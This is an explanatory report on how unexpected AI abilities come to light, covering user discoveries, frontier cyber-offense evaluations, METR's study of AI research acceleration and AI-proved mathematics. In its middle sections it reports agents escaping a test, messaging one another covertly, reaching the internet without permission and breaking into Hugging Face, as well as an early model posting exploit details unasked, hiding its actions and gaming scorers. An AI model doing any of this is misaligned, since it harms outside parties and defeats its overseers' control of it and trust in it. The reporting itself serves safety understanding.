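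Another group of specialists found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation had known of an underlying fault since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. The security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and one of its researchers identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. OpenAI's researchers identified the same flaw later that day, though this may not be independent confirmation, since Calif was working in a programme that OpenAI runs.

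Developers already test their models for skill at cyberattacks, so both cases involved a kind of ability that OpenAI had already considered. But the company couldn't easily have learned from its own tests how far outside specialists would get with this particular browser or language.

### Theory of mind, found and partly lost

Some discoveries look less impressive after other people examine them. In February 2023, Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3 released the previous November had solved 93% of a set of theory-of-mind tasks, about as many as a nine-year-old child. These tasks test the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says chocolate. A woman who has never seen the bag reads the label, and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. The model correctly answered chocolate.

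Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so the woman could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It also failed when she couldn't read the label. A child who understood the original story would probably have understood these versions too. Ullman's results suggest that the model had learned the pattern of such stories, which psychologists have been publishing since the 1980s, and was filling in the usual ending.

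Kosinski then designed a harder test, with new stories and control versions in which the character's belief is correct. In results he published in 2024, the same version of GPT-3 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old.

The fall from 93% to 20% overstates how much the first claim weakened. Under the new scoring, a model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight versions of the story correctly. If its errors were independent, a model that answered 82% of the versions correctly would pass only about 20% of the tasks. The same kind of scoring can make an ability seem to jump as models grow. Still, Ullman's examples are hard to reconcile with a nine-year-old's understanding, and the original claim about GPT-3 did not hold up. The later result for GPT-4 is better supported, because Kosinski designed the test with these criticisms in mind.

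### The cases compared

| Ability | Model | Who found it | Time after release | Had the developer tested for it? | Did anyone confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from descriptions | GPT-3 | a web developer | about a month after outside access | it had noticed some coding ability | yes, other users |
| Chess at club level | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | a software engineer | days | unknown, but it trained GPT-4 on chess games | yes, in hundreds of games |
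| Locating photographs | o3 | many users | days | yes, on an earlier model | yes, many users |
| Naming an author | Llama 3.1 405B (base) | a technology publication | over a year | unknown | one reported success |
| Erdős problem 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle | a user | about a month | on other hard mathematics | yes, a computer checked the proof |
| Two cipher puzzles | Claude Opus 5.5 | a user | weeks | unknown | yes, the puzzles' author |
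| Attack on Chrome | GPT-5.6 Sol | security specialists | within months | on cyberattacks in general | yes, Google |
| Flaws in PHP | GPT-5.6 Sol | security specialists | within months | on cyberattacks in general | yes, OpenAI's researchers |
| Theory of mind | GPT-3 (November 2022 version) | a psychologist | about two months | unknown | no, it weakened under testing |

Users found most of these abilities within months of release, and some within days. The "unknown" entries weaken the list as evidence about testing, because developers may have found those abilities before release without disclosing them.

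### Why users find what testers miss

The simplest reason users discover abilities that testers missed is that there are far more users. Suppose one person in 50,000 would think to try a certain task. A team of 100 testers drawn at random from users would have a 0.2% chance of including such a person, while a million users would include about 20. Developers can choose testers for their imagination or expertise, but they would have to choose extraordinarily well to make up for the difference in numbers.

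Users also behave in ways that developers don't think to test. When Microsoft gave testers its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it declared its love for one journalist and compared another to Hitler. Microsoft had missed a tendency rather than a capability, but unexpected use can reveal either. In *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023), Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, said the company "didn't quite predict that people would use the technology in this way". During development, its staff hadn't held hours-long conversations with the chatbot about personal matters. Such conversations were rare even among the testers. Microsoft told The Washington Post that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

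A million people had tried Microsoft's chatbot by then, but one employee asking it awkward questions for an afternoon might have found the problem. Critics cited in NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) similarly say that more laboratory testing could perhaps have caught it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tried to anticipate every type of interaction might take so long that its competitors would get ahead, but he still thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly. Both points seem right to the extent that long conversations were an obvious thing to test and most other uses are not.

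Expertise is harder for a developer to supply. Acher knew how to turn a few impressive games into a rating, and XBOW had spent months learning how to direct a model against Chrome. The largest AI companies hire security specialists, but no company can hire an expert in every subject in a model's training data. Experts also know which results would be remarkable. A tester who had never heard of Bouchaudy's ciphers could have seen a model solve one and mistaken it for an ordinary puzzle.

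Users also combine models with things the developer's testers didn't have. Slatton added little more than the right format, a list of moves instead of a conversation. Pliny set a prompt to run every day without supervision, and Barreto connected one company's model to another company's proof-writing system. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of models. With 10 models and 20 tools, there are 200 combinations of one model with one tool, and 1,900 of one model with two tools.

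### What case reports leave out

People report successes because they are interesting. Suppose 10,000 users each ask a model where a photograph was taken, and it guesses correctly once in 200 attempts. Fifty users will have a success to post, and someone who reads only those posts will think the model can locate photographs reliably. o3 did have this ability, since it also did well in games where somebody counted every round, but the viral posts alone couldn't have established that.

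Pliny's story has the same weakness. It includes two solved ciphers but leaves out how many problems the model attempted and abandoned, and how many other users gave a model similar instructions without success. Those numbers are important for estimating how often a model can solve such a cipher, or what it would cost to solve another, though they hardly matter for showing that a model can do it at all.

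Another problem is that a model may have seen the answers in its training data. The theory-of-mind stories resembled published ones, and the solutions to Weil's ten Erdős problems were already in the literature. The chess result may partly reflect familiar openings, though Acher's model also handled unusual ones, and a long game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. Outsiders usually can't search a closed model's training data, so the best checks use problems written after its release, altered versions of old problems, or problems whose answers only one trustworthy person knows.

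Some cases are also hard to repeat because the product changes. Microsoft updated its chatbot several times within days of the first complaints, and The Washington Post couldn't verify some of the screenshots users posted. A researcher who failed to reproduce a conversation a month later would have learned little about the original version.

The best remedy for most of these problems is to choose the tasks in advance and report every result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos, with occasional hints from people, reached the highest level of success on 21 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on two. Someone writing a case report about either model could truthfully have said that it had exploited Chrome, and readers would not have learned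 that Mythos succeeded about ten times as often. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, the company that launched the benchmark, warned against extending the results even to flaws in ordinary web applications.

Nobody has a comparable list for abilities in general. To estimate how often testing misses an ability, a researcher would need to know how many abilities users found and how many they looked for without finding. The few documented cases show that developers sometimes miss abilities, but they don't show how many remain undiscovered. Released models could have thousands more, or users may have already found nearly all the important ones. The cases also can't show whether such discoveries are becoming more common, because the number of people looking has grown enormously since 2020.

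## Abilities that surprised developers before release

Developers also find unexpected abilities in their own tests, and these are better documented than the ones users find because the company knows what it tried and when. The three best-documented cases date from 2026, and all involve breaking into software. Companies test heavily for that ability, and a computer can check whether an attack worked. A similar jump in persuasion, for example, would be harder to notice and prove.

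### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests, describes early signs in training that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking how an early version behaved before staff could use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got the model on 24 February. The company expected a strong model, but it seems to have been less ready for how good it would be at attacking software.

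An attacker needs to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, was far better at finding flaws than at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rapid improvement in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to write exploits for flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test and got partway another 29 times.

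Anthropic runs each new model on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash it causes on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets.

The Firefox figure of 181 counts successful attempts rather than distinct flaws. Anthropic later turned the test into a formal evaluation with 250 attempts, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. The test left out some of the browser's outer defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, a large improvement on Opus 4.6, which exploited one unreliably.

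Mythos Preview scored too high on existing benchmarks for them to measure its ability, so its developers had it look for unknown flaws in real programs. This also ensured that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

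The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. After asking the model for an exploit in the evening, even engineers with no formal security training had a working one the next morning. In one program that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, however, the model found a flaw but could not turn it into a working attack.

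Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret. The company did publish cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished findings, so it could later prove it had them. It also paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

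Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The training data is not public and may still have included a good deal of security material. Their explanation is plausible, though, because an exploit, like a long answer marked right or wrong as a whole, succeeds only if many steps in a row are correct. An ordinary improvement in coding could therefore look like a new skill.

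### Who received access

Anthropic withheld the model because the same skills help attackers and defenders, and it wanted defenders to have them first. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic held back its most capable model because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The system card states that the company's safety policy did not require this decision. The card assesses four kinds of risk under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of AI research. Cyberattacks are not among them, so Anthropic's formal process for judging catastrophic risk would not have blocked the model's release over this ability.

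Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and eleven other organisations began using the model to find and fix flaws. The eleven were mostly large technology and security companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

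By 6 October the company had set up three levels of access through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Hospitals, water companies and small businesses that were not partners had to rely on their suppliers to find the flaws and send them updates.

### Thirty-two steps

The best independent evidence comes from AISI, which tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold in a company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

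In May, AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results alongside those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Attempts that completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
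| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing nine successes at random between two sets of ten attempts would produce a difference of at least three about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, is more convincing because no model had completed it before. AISI concludes that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release. A safety report may therefore be out of date within weeks.

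These simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But it concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected companies on its own once inside their networks.

### How far ahead of the trend?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and the company planned to charge its partners for the model once their credits ran out. Sceptics could also point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches a different conclusion about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

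Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit ability. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons that showed the two models performing equally used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

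Anyone who had extended the 2025 trend would have expected a model this good at writing exploits in about November 2026. It arrived seven months earlier, so the timing was a real surprise and left less time to prepare than the trend implied.

The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. Epoch AI followed 21 organisations and found that the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought much new money for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

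The significance of that claim depends on what code the small models were given. Recognising a flaw in the right 50 lines is much easier than finding those 50 lines in a million. The small models' false alarm rate also matters, because a model that called every piece of code dangerous would recognise every flaw.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one, but the result suggests that the older tools had found nearly everything the new model could. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly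 in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That could matter a lot to maintainers, who have to read the reports.

Broader measures of ability differ on whether progress sped up around the time Mythos Preview appeared. On Epoch AI's general index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year since late 2024, so progress wasn't unusually fast in that period. Anthropic's own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, bends upwards at Mythos Preview, with recent progress 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period begins. Anthropic warns that few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely and that a different selection of benchmarks could change the result.

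Even if the bend is real, model size may explain it. *Claude Mythos #3*, in the newsletter thezvi, argues that Mythos Preview should be above the trend because it is larger than the Opus and Sonnet models that set it. A general index can also stay on trend while one skill improves sharply, just as a model's average error can hide a new ability. A bank worried about attacks on its website should therefore pay more attention to the exploit index than to the general one.

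AISI's results refute the charge that Anthropic made up the ability as marketing. Anthropic did have a commercial interest in sounding alarmed, but its main claim about exploits was true. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) also reported on launch day that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to give it only to a small group of companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

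Three months later, a test itself caused harm when OpenAI's agents escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have because it wanted to find the limits of what the models could do.

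The behaviour began long before the break-in. The dates below come from that account and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note for others in a shared system during training | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and using the notes |
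| 26–27 June | Some took control of the shared system | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use made the shared system crash | OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7–8 July | They got back onto the internet and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests |
| 10–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
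| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 13–19 July | They took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its staff and their AI agents had stopped the attack before OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

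Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had nevertheless seen parts of the behaviour weeks earlier. By 27 June they had traced suspicious activity to this evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. The managers who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI now concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It needed someone to put the reports together and have the authority to stop the run. A better test would not have helped, because the company already had the information.

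### What the agents were after

OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they produced a 91-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the missed warnings of May and June. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

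In its first disclosure of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the models were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's August account helps to reconcile these explanations. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. Some had read the benchmark's public documentation and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way past the check. OpenAI's own scorer made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days breaking into another company without improving their scores.

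The agents also kept working on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A person who made no progress for a day would probably have given up, but the agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a described flaw into a working exploit. In July, hundreds of agents on separate tasks also found one another, divided up the work and shared what they learned, though some got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. They found unknown flaws in a live company's systems without seeing the source code. ExploitGym was not designed to measure these abilities, and a score for a single agent working alone would not have measured most of what the group could do.

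OpenAI believes the agents' cooperation came from training that allowed them to work together. It later found that unauthorised messages and probing of the surroundings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. So OpenAI had trained the skill on purpose but was surprised by where the agents used it, whereas the surprise with Mythos Preview was how strong the skill was.

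OpenAI says the incident shows that abilities seen in simulated attacks carry over to the real world. This partly answers the question AISI had left open, since Hugging Face had real defenders. But those defenders caught the agents, and the agents were helped by working passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. The case shows that such an attack can get far into a real company, but it gives little evidence of how often one would succeed or what a criminal without OpenAI's computing power could do.

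### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI was already preparing a more capable model for release. The highest level of dangerous ability in its Preparedness Framework is Critical. In the 2025 version, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

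A test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so "cannot rule out" is an accurate way to report a result. Near the threshold, a company must risk either treating a harmless model as dangerous for a few weeks or running a dangerous model without enough protection while it waits for proof. In August, OpenAI accepted the first risk and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. That was sensible because, a month earlier, an unreleased internal model had caused damage in the Hugging Face incident.

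OpenAI released Astra in stages, starting with selected organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and business customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities in that field. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from almost everyone, whereas OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from Astra's other abilities. However, anyone who gets past the refusals has a model that OpenAI itself rates at its highest level of danger.

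OpenAI's "Critical" label was probably not just advertising. It brought delays and restrictions as well as publicity, and OpenAI later shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had only wanted to impress customers, it could have published a benchmark score. The label may still have promotional value, though, and OpenAI decides for itself when a model meets the threshold.

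### Where the tests fell short

Anthropic's tests detected Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software in time to change the release. They were less effective at detecting how early versions behaved. In one test, a researcher instructed an early version to try to escape from a closed environment and send a message, which it did. It then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions searched for passwords they were not supposed to have or, very rarely, hid what they had done.

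Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. Its automated checks consist mostly of simulated exchanges, which poorly imitate the long sessions on networked computers where the trouble occurred. Staff discovered the problem by using the model. The 24-hour review had not been long or realistic enough to show it.

Anthropic uses a set of AI research tasks to rule out dangerous levels of ability, on the principle that a model that fails them can't be a threat. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule out dangerous ability. The company still concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, but it based this mainly on the experience of staff who had worked with the model and seen it fail. It says it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

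Staff can also misjudge a model's abilities. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had already specified.

Cheating also makes high scores harder to trust. On one research task, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the part of the program that the test was timing, which made the program look much faster than it was. On another, it found the data that the scorer used and trained on it. Anthropic had never seen either trick in these evaluations, and it excluded the affected runs from the scores. It found the cheating by checking the record of every run, and human reviewers also examined every attempt that got the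 maximum score.

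## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the public learned of it only because of the attack. Every developer has some models that outsiders can't use, at least while it tests them before release. It is much harder to find out how far ahead those models are, because the only evidence is one detailed study of one company, results that companies chose to publish, and what employees have told reporters.

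### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

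thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and counts of the code its teams wrote. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits to run them.

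METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's method gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. It expects the model's score on that benchmark to be

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 0.2, a model ten points above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model thirty points above it scores 99.8%. All the benchmarks share one scale, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. The index becomes imprecise when a model's ability is far above the difficulty of every benchmark, because large differences in ability then produce tiny differences in score.

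Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary, that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR also considered the evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

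### What the unreleased models add to the estimate

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to the article, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either. The unreleased models matter more for determining what kind of change took place. Suppose a company that used to gain 15 points a year gained 29 in one year. It may have found a way to improve twice as fast, or it may have made a single jump of 14 points and otherwise kept to its old pace. Both would produce the same total for the year, so telling them apart requires testing models built afterward, and outsiders can't test the newest of those.

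With internal models on the chart, one can no longer argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue this. Mythos is the obvious candidate for a jump because it was larger than the models before it.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redraws METR's chart in several ways and finds that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, still fits the data quite well. Overall, Anthropic's progress has probably sped up for longer than one model can explain, but the figure of 1.9 is quite uncertain.

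The index may also exaggerate what the models can do outside tests. METR lists this as a limitation, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, but adds that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is far messier than benchmarks, and that the length of real-world tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released little.

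### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR thinks most of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%, with high uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would still have been improving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers and does little research entirely on its own.

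Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review, it had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and question framing.

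Even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work that AI speeds up twelvefold and half on waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The project would then take 54% as long, so it would move about 1.8 times as fast. A very large gain for individuals is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for the company.

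The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a good objection to giving AI the credit (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, which is visible in the public index even without internal models. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

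METR partly agrees, saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. A one-time improvement in training methods should make the line steeper and then stay straight, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should make it bend upwards again. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours the second explanation, but readers can't judge how strong that evidence is.

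### What Anthropic removed

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

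Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also apply to evidence that embarrassed the company, so an outsider can't infer much from a redaction.

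Critics have drawn different conclusions from the gaps. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. thezvi thinks METR published only the part of the argument it was allowed to make and was implying that a stronger case exists. That goes a little further than METR, which says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

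The figure of 1.9 is therefore better supported than the other claims, because METR could publish the index chart it came from. METR's claims about AI's share and about the absence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months rest mainly on its judgement. METR has little confidence in its view on obstacles, having changed its mind several times as new information arrived.

METR's report covers only Anthropic. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is its perplexity series, which comes from the company itself.

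### Mathematics from models nobody else can use

Mathematical results are unusual evidence about internal models because outsiders can check them without access to the model. OpenAI's July 2025 olympiad result was an early case. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that the unreleased model solved five of the six problems under competition conditions, without tools or the internet, and that three former medallists marked its proofs. OpenAI did not plan to release the model in the following months, according to Cumhuriyet's *Deneysel bir OpenAI modeli matematik olimpiyatlarında altın madalya kazandı*.

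By autumn 2026 the problems were ones no human had solved. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unnamed internal model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought significant into 372 families. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had previously been able to exclude them only from an ever-thinner strip.

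This is much better evidence than a list of successes because it includes the number of problems attempted. Fewer than one problem in ten led to a published family. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can buy. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total was more like thirty hours per published family, which a university department could still afford. So a huge computing budget probably doesn't explain most of these results, and the internal model seems to be better at mathematics than the ones on sale.

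It is less certain how many of the results are correct. Some come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI concedes that others may contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study which found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code published with it do not contain the same proof, though the study's lead researcher thinks the code does solve the problem. On 26 October OpenAI also said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the prize problems. Outsiders cannot yet count this as an ability of the model, because OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it.

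A panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to name their models, publish their prompts, and stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. According to Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques*, OpenAI followed only some of this advice. It published the results quickly and disclosed the computing cost, but did not name the model or publish the prompts.

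### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Outsiders therefore had to check the statement as well as the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's statement to the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard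 mathematics library, and that separate programs then validated the proof. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and the library, certified both.

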